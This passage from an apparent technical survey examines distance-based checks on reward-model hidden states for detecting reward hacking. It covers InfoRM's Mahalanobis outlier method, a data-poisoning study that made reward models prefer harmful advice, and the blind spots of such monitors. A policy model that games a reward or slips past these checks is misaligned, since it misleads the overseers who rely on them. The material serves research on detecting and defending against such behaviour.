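Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, got better results by computing a distance for every token and then averaging the distances. Earlier methods had generally averaged the hidden states first. The difference follows from an identity. For $n$ tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and average $\bar h$, and the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ throughout,

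$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D^2(h_i) = D^2(\bar h) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|W(h_i-\bar h)\|^2.$$

Averaging the hidden states first keeps only $D^2(\bar h)$ and discards the spread within the answer. If two tokens lie 3 standard deviations from the mean in opposite directions, their average hidden state is at distance 0, but their average squared distance is 9.

The choice of reference set mattered as well. Vazhentsev and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance only from tokens in answers that met a quality criterion. On medical questions and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, this raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3. Middle layers mostly worked better than the last one. Since the best layer varied by task, they also trained a linear regression to predict answer quality from the distances at all layers. These are PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B:

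| Task | Answer probability alone | Token-level distances | Relative token-level distances | Relative distances and answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
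| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The distances contain information about answer quality in most of these tasks, though not for news summaries. But the regression learned from quality labels, so the table overstates what an unsupervised distance could do. The regression also generalised poorly. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the combined score on other datasets, its PRR fell from 0.58 to 0.30 on the medical questions and from 0.35 to 0.12 on TruthfulQA, where answer probability alone reached 0.28. A policy in reinforcement learning moves away from its earlier responses by design, so the performance of a reliability check could drop similarly.

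A reward model computes its score from one token rather than an average, so the loss of within-answer spread doesn't directly explain how well a distance measured at that token would perform. The result on reference sets may carry over more easily. It suggests including only responses whose rewards are known to be accurate in the reference set, rather than all familiar responses.

### Comparison with nearest-neighbour distance

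The Mahalanobis distance reduces the reference set to a mean and a covariance. With 4,096 coordinates, this takes about 8.4 million numbers, however many responses the set contains. A nearest-neighbour score over 100,000 responses requires storing about 410 million. The Mahalanobis distance also has no hubs, since it doesn't compare individual points.

However, the Mahalanobis distance treats the reference set as one cloud around one centre, so it can miss a response that lies between clusters. In the earlier example of two clusters in 100 coordinates, suppose a response is halfway between the clusters and ordinary in the other 99 coordinates. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 99, which looks normal because the average for familiar responses is 100. Its Euclidean distance to a typical reference point is about 17.3, compared with 14.1 between two points in the same cluster, so a nearest-neighbour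 score on the original vectors could detect it.

Measuring the distance to the nearest of several cluster means avoids this problem if the developer can identify the clusters. Separate means aren't always necessary, though. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, a single Gaussian that ignored the classes had the same AUROC, 93.9%, as a model with a separate mean for each class.

In direct comparisons on images, the Mahalanobis distance often did better than nearest neighbours. In Müller and Hein's tests, nearest neighbours wrongly accepted 48.9% of unfamiliar images, more than the Mahalanobis distance did with or without length normalisation. In Ahnouch and Elaachak's tests, the Mahalanobis distance did better in three of four settings. The neighbour scores used cosines or length-normalised vectors and apparently no whitening, so part of the difference may come from how directions were scaled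 rather than from the use of neighbours. For code, Ievtushenko and colleagues got much better results from neighbours than from the Mahalanobis distance, although their version of the distance ignored correlations.

The two approaches can also be combined by whitening first and then finding the nearest reference point $x_i$:

$$\min_i\,(h-x_i)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-x_i).$$

Zozoulenko and colleagues tested a version of this on 12 real collections of time series, and it detected unfamiliar series better than the corresponding distance from the mean. The invariance proof still applies, because the only property of the mean it uses is that the mean shifts with the data. The combination no longer depends on a single centre, but it can have hubs again. It also doesn't restore the influence of the head, since each direction contributes 2 on average to the squared distance between two random reference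 points, whatever its original variance.

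## The geometry of reward models at the scored token

Most of the measurements so far come from language models, search models and image encoders. A reward model usually starts as a language model, but training on preferences changes its hidden states. The few direct measurements of reward models show that their hidden states lie in a narrow cone with very unequal variance, and that a short training run can shrink the distances between them severalfold.

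### Training through a single vector

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, work out how the Bradley-Terry loss acts on a preference pair. If $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\Delta = w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$ is the reward gap, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_c} = -\sigma(-\Delta)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_r} = \sigma(-\Delta)\,w.$$

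Training therefore pushes $h_c$ along $w$ and $h_r$ the opposite way. The factor scaling this push shrinks as the gap grows, from 0.5 at $\Delta = 0$ to 0.007 at $\Delta = 5$. Neither gradient has a component perpendicular to $w$, so changes in perpendicular directions do not affect the loss. Hidden states still move in those directions during training, because each weight in the network affects many directions at once.

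The vector $w$ hardly changes during training. Hong and colleagues found that its length stayed close to its initial value of 1, and Puri and Prakash found that fine-tuning rotated it by less than half a degree. Training lowers the loss almost entirely by moving the hidden states.

In the Llama-based reward model that Puri and Prakash studied, hidden states at the scored token had a length of about 146. The average hidden state of a good response had a cosine of 0.21 with $w$, so only about 4% of its squared length lay along $w$. The other 96% affected distances but not the reward.

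### Compression after narrow fine-tuning

Puri and Prakash tested whether a little harmful training data could corrupt a reward model. They fine-tuned each of two strong open models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 pairs of responses to requests for medical or financial advice. One response in each pair gave sound advice and the other gave plausible but harmful advice, and the labels marked the harmful one as preferred. As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the labels favoured the politer one.

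They tested the models on 799 new pairs, written by a different language model and covering eight areas of advice. The Llama model never preferred the harmful response before fine-tuning. It did so in 88% of pairs after the medical fine-tuning and in 9.5% after the politeness fine-tuning.

For each pair they also measured the cosine between the final-layer hidden states of the two responses. The table gives the angle that corresponds to the average cosine.

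| Model and position | Before | After politeness data | After harmful medical data | After harmful financial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, scored token | 27.6° | 4.0° | 3.5° | 4.0° |
| Llama, average over response tokens | 28.8° | 23.9° | 22.2° | 22.5° |
| Qwen, scored token | 31.3° | 8.0° | 11.8° | 11.7° |
| Qwen, average over response tokens | 17.9° | 13.2° | 11.2° | 13.1° |

At the scored token, the harmless politeness data shrank the angle about as much as the harmful data did, so harmful content can't be the cause. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, but the angle also shrank in two runs that trained all the weights of the Llama model. Averages over the response tokens changed much less.

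Ordinary preference training seems to widen the angle between the responses instead of shrinking it. The angle was about 19° in the language models from which Skywork built the two reward models, so it had grown before Puri and Prakash's fine-tuning shrank it. It also grew when they trained language models on the same harmful pairs with DPO, from 19.0° to more than 50° in the Llama model. DPO has no scalar head, but its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, so the form of the loss alone doesn't explain the compression.

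One possible cause is the size of the initial reward gaps. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model scored sound responses 37 points higher on average. Once the labels are reversed, a pair with that gap has a loss of about 37, while a pair with no gap has a loss of 0.69, so shrinking every gap lowers the loss quickly. This explanation fits the politeness data less well, since the average gap there was only about 1. All the runs also included a small term that pulls rewards towards zero, which may have contributed.

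The evidence is limited because both reward models come from one developer, nearly every configuration was run only once, and all the test prompts ask for advice.

### A cone arranged by quality

Puri and Prakash report a ratio called collinearity, which is the length of the average hidden state divided by the average length of the hidden states. They computed it separately for sound and harmful responses, and it was at least 0.97 in every model. If the lengths are similar, the square of this ratio is the average cosine between responses of the same class, as in the earlier comparison of code models. The average cosine was therefore at least 0.94. In the Llama model, the average cosine was about 0.98 before fine-tuning and above 0.99 after it.

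These reward models clearly have a cone at the scored token. It may be somewhat wider for a more varied set of prompts.

The same figures give the typical angle between two responses of the same class to different prompts, which can be compared with the angles between sound and harmful responses to the same prompt:

| Model | Same class, different prompts | Same prompt, sound and harmful |
|---|---|---|
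| Llama, before fine-tuning | 12–13° | 27.6° |
| Llama, after harmful medical data | about 3° | 3.5° |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 18–20° | 31.3° |
| Qwen, after harmful medical data | about 17° | 11.8° |

Before fine-tuning, two sound answers to unrelated questions were much closer together than a sound and a harmful answer to the same question, so the hidden state at the scored token depended more on the quality of the advice than on its subject. I calculate from the published angles and reward gaps that $w$ accounts for about a third of the squared distance between the sound and harmful responses in the Llama model.

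If the reference set contains only preferred responses, a bad response will look unfamiliar just because it is bad, which its low reward already shows. Including the rejected responses from the preference data should reduce this problem.

### Thresholds and checkpoints

Two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so an angle of 27.6° gives a distance of 0.48, and 3.5° gives 0.06. Suppose a developer flags a response if its length-normalised hidden state is more than 0.3 from every reference point. Before fine-tuning, a typical harmful response would be 0.48 from the sound response to the same prompt, which is above the threshold. After fine-tuning, it would be 0.06 away, a fifth of the threshold.

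The distances between familiar responses shrink too. Without length normalisation, the typical distance between two sound responses in the Llama model fell from about 30 to about 8 after the medical fine-tuning. If the developer recomputes the reference hidden states with the new model but keeps the old threshold, nearly every response will pass.

Keeping the old reference hidden states causes the opposite error. The average sound response had a component of about 30 along $w$ before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. Sound responses had typically been about 21 from their mean, so a shift of 30 would make even ordinary ones look unfamiliar.

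A constant correction factor would not fix this, because the medical fine-tuning of the Qwen model cut the distance between sound and harmful responses by a factor of 2.7 but reduced the spread within each class by only about a tenth. The developer has to run the reference responses through the new checkpoint, recompute the mean and covariance, and set the threshold again.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ needs the same treatment. After the politeness fine-tuning, the Llama model's average reward gap was about 12 times smaller, and the distance between sound and harmful responses was about seven times smaller. A penalty proportional to distance would therefore be almost twice as large relative to the rewards.

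The change can happen early in training. Sound and harmful responses made different angles with $w$, but after 10 of 63 training steps that difference had fallen by 70% in the Llama model and 60% in the Qwen model. An ordinary benchmark might not reveal the change. The Llama models trained on harmful data lost only about five percentage points on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model picks the best response.

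This matters only when the reward model changes, for example when a developer retrains it between reinforcement learning runs or adapts one that somebody else released. The reward model often stays fixed during a single run.

### The spread of hidden-state lengths

Since $w$ has a length of about 1, the reward is roughly $\|h\|\cos\psi$, where $\psi$ is the angle between $h$ and $w$. Training can widen a reward gap by changing the directions of the hidden states or their lengths. Hong and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B through reward-model training and found that the distance between preferred and rejected responses kept growing. The variance of this distance also grew, with a lengthening tail of very distant pairs. They argue that an excessive spread in hidden-state lengths is the main reason reward models do badly on new data.

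Their remedy adds the squared average reward of each training batch to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \gamma\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r(x_i,y_{i,c}) + r(x_i,y_{i,r})\big)\right)^2,$$

where $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $\gamma$ is a weight. Hong and colleagues describe this term as pushing back on each response in proportion to its own reward. The formula doesn't quite do that, because its gradient with respect to a reward is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every response. The term fixes the overall level of the rewards, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free, and it can restrain outliers only indirectly.

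It reduced the spread of lengths in the experiments, and the range of lengths stayed similar on new prompts and on responses from new models. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the strongest setting raised accuracy on the hardest comparisons from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easiest from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

The results for policies were better. Hong and colleagues scored the policies with another reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The scores levelled off halfway through training when the policy learned from an ordinary reward model, but kept rising when it learned from the regularised one. In a separate test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the regularised one led to responses that were 40% shorter, with a 7% higher win rate.

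Because of this spread in length, a difference in length can affect a distance check more than a difference in direction. Two hidden states that point the same way but have lengths of 100 and 160 are 60 apart, while two of length 100 separated by 27.6°, the angle between sound advice and harmful advice, are 48 apart. Hong and colleagues also note that hidden states tend to be longer where rewards are high, so an unnormalised distance from the mean may partly measure the reward. A penalty based on that distance would then apply to high-scoring responses in general, including good ones.

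Length normalisation avoids this, but not every reward model needs it. In Puri and Prakash's Llama model before fine-tuning, the vectors for harmful responses had an average length of 146.4 and those for sound responses 146.7, so nearly all of the 37-point reward gap came from differences in direction. But lengths can vary widely even when the averages are close, so a developer should look at the full range of lengths in the reference set.

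### Variance in few directions

Hong and colleagues also measured an effective rank for an earlier Skywork reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Their version is the exponential of the entropy of the hidden-state matrix's singular values, normalised to sum to 1. It was 23.3 on the model's training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, out of 4,096 possible directions. They apparently didn't centre the matrix, so the mean offset lowers both figures, and they aren't directly comparable with the effective ranks given earlier.

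The increase in effective rank on new data suggests that new responses vary in directions the training data hardly used. This is encouraging for distance checks, because the Mahalanobis distance is especially sensitive to those directions. With the regulariser, the effective rank barely changed, from 33.5 on the training data to 33.6 on RM-Bench. A distance check might therefore have less to detect in a more robust reward model, although two datasets can have the same effective rank and still occupy different directions.

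### Distance, reward and the type of task

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared 300 pairs of responses and found that the more similar their hidden states were, the smaller the difference in their rewards. The rewards came from the Skywork Llama model that Puri and Prakash studied, but the hidden states came from another network, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and were averaged over all tokens at layer 30. The result shows that a language model's hidden states contain information related to reward, but it provides little evidence about geometry at the scored token.

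Inside a reward model, part of this relationship is a matter of algebra:

$$|r(x,y) - r(x',y')| = |w \cdot (h - h')| \le \|w\|\,\|h-h'\|.$$

With $\|w\| = 1$, two hidden states that are 5 apart can't differ in reward by more than 5. A response with a close neighbour therefore gets nearly the same reward as that neighbour, whether or not the two are equally good. A hacked response whose hidden state is very close to that of a good response will get both a high reward and a low uncertainty score.

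Such errors are probably more common in some tasks than in others. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, measured distances between preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench, an earlier test of reward models. Pairs from reasoning tasks were closest together, and pairs about safety or general chat were much farther apart. A correct program may differ from a faulty one by a single character, whereas a refusal differs from a harmful answer in almost every sentence. A single distance threshold will therefore tend to be least sensitive to errors in reasoning.

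The Bradley-Terry loss may help to keep these pairs close. The size of its gradient with respect to $w$ is

$$\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right\| = \sigma(-\Delta)\,\|h_c - h_r\|,$$

so if the model is equally wrong about two pairs, the closer pair produces the smaller update. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in the gradient for the whole network. They corrected for it by dividing each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average of distances. This raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning tasks by more than five percentage points in some settings. They needed the running average because the scale of the hidden states can drift during training, which is another reason not to carry a fixed threshold from one checkpoint to the next.

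### Directions that track length

A long response may also look unfamiliar just because it is long. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, searched five reward models for directions that track length in the final-layer hidden state at the last token. They had a language model expand correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to an average of 477. In some of the models, a linear classifier could separate the long answers from the short ones almost perfectly.

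In a Llama-based reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the classifier's AUROC was 99.6%, but after Fein and colleagues removed a single direction from the hidden states, a new classifier reached only 50.9%, about chance. Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model was an exception. AUROC fell only from 100% to 77.0%, so the model must encode length along more than one direction.

The length direction can be obvious in the hidden states but have little effect on the reward. In Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing it only reduced the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 10.7 to 10.1. Across the five models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the direction also made rewards depend less on length when the models chose the best of 64 responses. On mathematics problems, the average absolute correlation between reward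 and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007.

A developer could remove the same direction from the copy of the hidden state used for distances, which would make long but honest responses look less unusual. But extra length is a common form of reward hacking, and the check would no longer detect it. Comparing each response with reference responses of similar length has the same drawback. If length is the suspected exploit, it is simpler to monitor the word count directly and use the distance check for other changes.

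Fein and colleagues don't report how much of the total variance lies along the length direction. An AUROC near 100% shows that long and short answers differ consistently along it, but a small, consistent difference may contribute little to Euclidean distance. Whitening would give that difference more weight if the reference set varies little in length.

### Rogue dimensions and hubs

There appear to be no published measurements of rogue dimensions or hubs in reward models, so the evidence has to come from language models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* links rogue dimensions to predicting frequent tokens in five of the eight language models it examined. A reward model no longer predicts tokens, so rogue dimensions lose that function, but preference training does not specifically penalize them.

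The values in Llama models seem too small for a single coordinate to create the cone. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found no value above about 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In a hidden state of length 146, a coordinate of 40 would account for 7.5% of the squared length, while the mean offset in the Llama reward model accounts for about 97%. This comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different models, and one may have been taken before the final normalisation and the other after it. A coordinate with a 7.5% share would still be a rogue dimension if it varied a lot between responses.

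Massive activations are less of a concern because they mostly occur at tokens other than the scored one. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that they diminish in the final layers.

Hubs are harder to predict. Nielsen and colleagues found them in all five language models they tested. The strong mean offset in reward models should make hubs more likely when a developer compares embeddings by cosine similarity without centring them first. Uniform compression should not create new hubs, because every point keeps the same neighbours, but the Qwen results show that compression can be uneven.

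A developer can measure both properties from a few thousand stored hidden states, but would have to repeat the measurements for a check that uses a different vector. For example, Miao and colleagues' method computes distances in a separate latent space inside the reward model.

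## Distance scores tested on reward-hacked responses

The most direct evidence that distance can identify reward-hacked responses comes from InfoRM, a reward model with an extra stage between the hidden state and the reward. Its developers measure distances in that stage, where the vectors have far fewer coordinates than a hidden state. They found that outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking in an ordinary reward model.

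### A narrow latent vector

In *InfoRM* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop reward models from relying on features, such as length, that accompany good responses without making them good. They used an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about its input a network can pass on, so that training favours information that helps predict people's choices.

In an ordinary reward model, the scalar head reads the hidden state directly. InfoRM first turns the hidden state into a mean $m_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$ for each of $K$ latent coordinates. It then draws a latent vector $z$ with some random noise,

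$$z_k = m_k + s_k\,\epsilon_k,$$

where each $\epsilon_k$ comes from a standard normal distribution. A small network called the decoder computes the reward from $z$. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus, for both responses in a pair, the term

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(m_k^2 + s_k^2 - 1 - \ln s_k^2\big).$$

Half the sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the response's latent distribution and a standard Gaussian, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The divergence is zero only if every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, in which case the latent vector is noise and gives the decoder no information about the response. Using a coordinate to carry information increases the penalty, so training favors it only if better predictions reduce the loss by more than the penalty adds.

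Miao and colleagues tried latent vectors with 16 to 512 coordinates, and 128 worked best. Leaving out ties, a policy trained with 128 coordinates beat its starting point in 75.8% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts, against 60.8% with 16 and 64.8% with 512. In their 2025 follow-up, they chose between 128 and 256 coordinates. The hidden state in Llama2-7B, one of the models they used, has 4,096 coordinates.

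### Shaping the geometry during training

Centring, standardising and whitening correct the geometry of a network after training, whereas InfoRM's extra loss term shapes it during training by pulling the representation of every response towards the same isotropic Gaussian. A large mean offset or rogue dimension would therefore add a large penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a coordinate whose mean is 10 for every response adds 5 to the loss per response, while a model that gives 50/50 predictions for every pair has a Bradley-Terry loss of only 0.69.

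The rescaling itself does not improve the Mahalanobis distance, however, because invertible linear rescaling of the latent means leaves their Mahalanobis distances unchanged. In the published pseudocode, a single linear layer computes those means from the hidden state. The pull towards a Gaussian can therefore help this distance only by changing what the network encodes or which 128 directions of the hidden state the layer keeps.

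Keeping fewer directions could make unfamiliar responses much easier to detect. In the earlier example, their squared distance was 30 higher than that of familiar responses, which was only a third of a standard deviation with 4,096 directions. With 128 directions, the standard deviation is 16, so the same difference is almost two standard deviations, if the linear layer preserves it.

### Hacked responses as outliers

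Miao and colleagues tested the idea on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary conversations, trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference data, and then ran reinforcement learning. Their reference set is responses from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. The prompts came from 15 datasets, including everyday instructions, common misconceptions and unsafe requests.

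GPT-4 labelled the hacked responses. Its prompt lists three signs of hacking: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. In one published example, a user asks what soil suits a cactus. The response gives sensible advice on drainage and acidity, wishes the user luck, and then continues with instructions for moving a succulent outdoors.

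In all 60 combinations of model and dataset, the labelled responses lay well outside the reference cloud in InfoRM's latent space, while the same policies' other responses mostly lay within it. Miao and colleagues show this with plots of the Mahalanobis distances and with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together. They don't report an AUROC, so their results are hard to compare with the detection results for images and code.

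InfoRM can also monitor a policy that learns from a different reward model. In the 2024 experiments, many of the outliers came from policies trained on an ordinary reward model, whose responses Miao and colleagues then passed through InfoRM. The reward for such a policy doesn't depend on whether its latent vectors in InfoRM look normal. A policy trained on InfoRM's own reward is harder to monitor, because the distance comes from the same network that overrates the response, and that network may also place the response close to good ones.

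### Mahalanobis, Euclidean and cosine distance

Miao and colleagues compared three distances in the latent space, using Llama2-7B and the AlpacaFarm instructions. The hacked responses formed a separate group by Mahalanobis distance but overlapped heavily with the others by Euclidean distance. The cosine distances of all responses clustered near zero.

This is surprising if the latent space is as round as the loss term is meant to make it, because Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances from the mean rank points in the same order in a round cloud. The large difference between them implies that the latent vectors still have very unequal variance across directions. The cosine result suggests that their mean is also far from the origin. If Miao and colleagues measured cosine distance from the average reference response, values near zero mean that all the latent vectors point in nearly the same direction.

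One possible explanation is that the network leaves many latent coordinates unused. Their means would stay close to zero for every response, and a few active coordinates would contain most of the variance and the offset. The Mahalanobis distance weights the nearly unused coordinates as much as the active ones. Hacked responses may therefore stand out in the tail, as unfamiliar images often did.

The comparison omits centred cosine and standardised Euclidean distance, either of which might have narrowed the gap. It also covers only one model and one dataset.

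Euclidean distance had seemed to work in 2024, when Miao and colleagues used it in a Cluster Separation Index. To compute the index, they grouped a policy's responses into clusters and measured the Euclidean distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reference response. They then multiplied each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and added up the results. For a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, just as outliers appeared in the plots.

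Both results can be right, because averaging a cluster removes much of the variation between individual responses. The index can therefore detect that a policy has drifted even if Euclidean distance can't identify which responses are hacked. But the index could miss some outliers. The clustering algorithm leaves isolated points unassigned, and the published pseudocode appears to treat all of them as one more cluster, so outliers on opposite sides of the reference cloud could average out to a point in the middle of it.

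### Outliers in an ordinary reward model

Both papers repeat the t-SNE plot for a reward model without a bottleneck. That model's latent space was more spread out and more complicated than InfoRM's, and some of the outliers were not hacked responses. Miao and colleagues conclude that the link between hacking and outliers is unique to InfoRM, and that their distance-based methods apply only to it.

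The plot is a reason for caution about ordinary reward models, but it doesn't establish much. A t-SNE map doesn't preserve large distances, so a point at the edge of the map may not have a large Mahalanobis distance. A fair comparison would standardise or whiten the ordinary model's hidden states, then compute the same distance in both models. Even within InfoRM, whether hacked responses stood out depended on the choice of distance.

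### A penalty on distance

Miao and colleagues also use the distance to change the reward during reinforcement learning:

$$r^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference responses' latent vectors. A weight of $\lambda = 0.1$ worked best. If the reference vectors were Gaussian with 128 coordinates, a typical response would be about 11.3 from the mean and lose 1.1 points of reward, and a response twice as far away would lose 2.3.

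They compared this penalty with no penalty and with a KL penalty. The KL penalty is the usual way to keep a policy close to its starting point, and it acts on the probabilities of individual tokens. All the policies in the table were trained with InfoRM, and GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. The figures are averages over the four language models and show how the distance penalty did against each alternative.

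| Prompts | Win / tie / loss against no penalty | Win / tie / loss against a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 29.3% / 47.6% / 23.1% | 55.3% / 29.0% / 15.7% |
| AlpacaFarm | 29.8% / 46.7% / 23.5% | 44.6% / 38.3% / 17.1% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.9% / 41.6% / 18.5% | 31.7% / 42.1% / 26.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3% / 39.3% / 19.4% | 33.5% / 41.0% / 25.5% |

The prompts in the first two rows are mainly requests for help, and those in the last two are about safety. Compared with no penalty, the distance penalty helped most on the safety prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking late in training. But on those prompts it was only slightly better than a KL penalty. It beat the KL penalty by much more on requests for help, where Miao and colleagues found no clear hacking even without a penalty. Much of that advantage probably comes from restricting the policy less than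 the KL penalty does, rather than from catching more hacked responses.

The distance penalty changed some results on safety prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic-Harmless, InfoRM alone lost to an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, winning 29.7% of comparisons and losing 37.8%. With the distance penalty added, InfoRM won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

Miao and colleagues call their penalty theoretically equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises the lowest reward that is still compatible with the preference data. Suppose the reward is linear, $\theta \cdot z$, and the data narrow the weights $\theta$ down to an ellipsoid around the best estimate $\hat\theta$. The lowest possible reward for a response is then

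$$\hat\theta \cdot z - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z},$$

where $B$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. This has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' uncertainty, and like theirs it measures distance from the origin. Miao and colleagues then replace the origin with the reference mean. That step is reasonable, because only differences in reward matter, and the lowest reward relative to the average response does contain $z-\mu$.

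The other assumptions are harder to accept. The proof assumes a linear decoder, but InfoRM's is not linear. It also requires latent vectors that average to zero, which is hard to reconcile with cosine distances that are all near zero. Finally, it treats the responses in the preference data as independent draws from the model before reinforcement learning, but here they came from Anthropic's datasets, and the two responses in each pair answer the same prompt. The derivation explains why someone might choose a penalty of this form, but "equivalent" is too strong.

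### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

To follow hacking over a training run, Miao and colleagues turn the distances into a single number, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP):

1. Pass the reference responses and the policy's current responses through InfoRM to get their latent vectors.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance from the reference responses, and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ of each of the policy's responses.
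3. Find the probability that a chi-squared variable with $K$ degrees of freedom would exceed $D^2$.
4. Flag the response if this probability is below 0.01. MOP is the share of responses flagged.

Step 4 flags squared distances above 168 when there are 128 coordinates, and above 312 when there are 256. With 128 coordinates, the average squared distance for a Gaussian reference set is 128.

For policies trained on an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In tests on Llama2-7B with two datasets, stopping training when MOP rose gave better policies than using a KL penalty. This is useful evidence because GPT-4 judged the final policies without using the distances. Miao and colleagues also used MOP to set $\beta$ and $\lambda$, since it rose late in training when either was below 0.1.

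MOP was lowest for policies trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty. This is expected because the penalty trains the policy to reduce the distance that MOP measures, so it would lower MOP whether or not the policy had stopped hacking.

### False alarms at the 1% level

If the chi-squared assumption holds, MOP should be about 1% for new responses from the model before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues do not report the measured rate. The nearest substitute is MOP at the start of training, when the policy has hardly changed, which they describe only as low.

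There are good reasons to expect the test to flag more than 1% of familiar responses. One is that their squared deviations may share a common factor, like the one that made the test flag 31% of CLIP's images. The effect is weaker with fewer coordinates, but if the factor typically varies by 20%, the test still flags about 10% of familiar responses with 128 coordinates.

A small reference set also raises the rate of false flags, even if the data are perfectly Gaussian. With 128 coordinates, the test would flag about 14% of new responses of the same kind if the mean and covariance were estimated from 1,000 responses, and 1.4% if they were estimated from 10,000.

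Miao and colleagues say in a footnote that they use Mahalanobis distance to keep only the samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid. This makes the reference responses better fit the Gaussian assumption, but it doesn't change the new responses being tested. If the filter removes 10% of the reference responses, about 10% of new ordinary responses will also fall outside the ellipsoid, and the test may count many of them as hacked.

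According to another footnote, they apply a "locality-preserving mapping" to the latent vectors, which makes hacked responses easier to distinguish as outliers. They don't name the mapping. If it isn't linear, the invariance of the Mahalanobis distance no longer applies, and Gaussian latent vectors may not stay Gaussian. If it resembles t-SNE, where each point's position depends on all the others, a policy's responses could affect where the reference responses end up. The penalty formula doesn't include this mapping, so MOP and the penalty may not use quite the same distance.

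Setting the threshold from held-out familiar responses, as suggested earlier, would avoid most of these problems. The developer could then check the false-alarm rate on another 10,000 familiar responses, where a true rate of 1% would show up as 0.8% to 1.2%.

### GPT-4 as labeller and judge

GPT-4's labels don't quite measure reward hacking. The labelling prompt contains the user's query and the response but not the reward, so a rambling response counts as hacked even if the reward model scored it badly. The prompt also covers only obvious faults. A fluent response that flatters the user or confidently gives a wrong answer might earn a high reward and still be labelled "not hacked". If its latent vector lay inside the reference cloud, it would appear in the plots as a correctly placed normal response.

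GPT-4 labelled only responses generated after reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether an equally long-winded or overcautious response from the original model would also be an outlier. Length is an obvious possible explanation, since policies trained on the ordinary reward model wrote much longer responses than those trained on InfoRM. Miao and colleagues do not compare hacked and normal responses of the same length, or check how well word count alone would identify hacked responses.

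The same 2023 version of GPT-4 was also the judge for AlpacaFarm. A fault that GPT-4 tends to overlook would be missing from both the labels and the win rates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the win rates also depend on the wording of the prompt.

The 2024 InfoRM simulations didn't use GPT-4. A larger reward model, based on Vicuna-7B, stood in for human judgement and labelled the training pairs for smaller ones. When a policy was trained against an ordinary reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, its reward kept rising while its score from the larger model eventually fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when the researchers reversed 25% of the labels. This supports InfoRM as a reward model, but the simulations didn't test whether distance identifies the responses on which the two models' scores diverge.

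### Other distance-aware reward models

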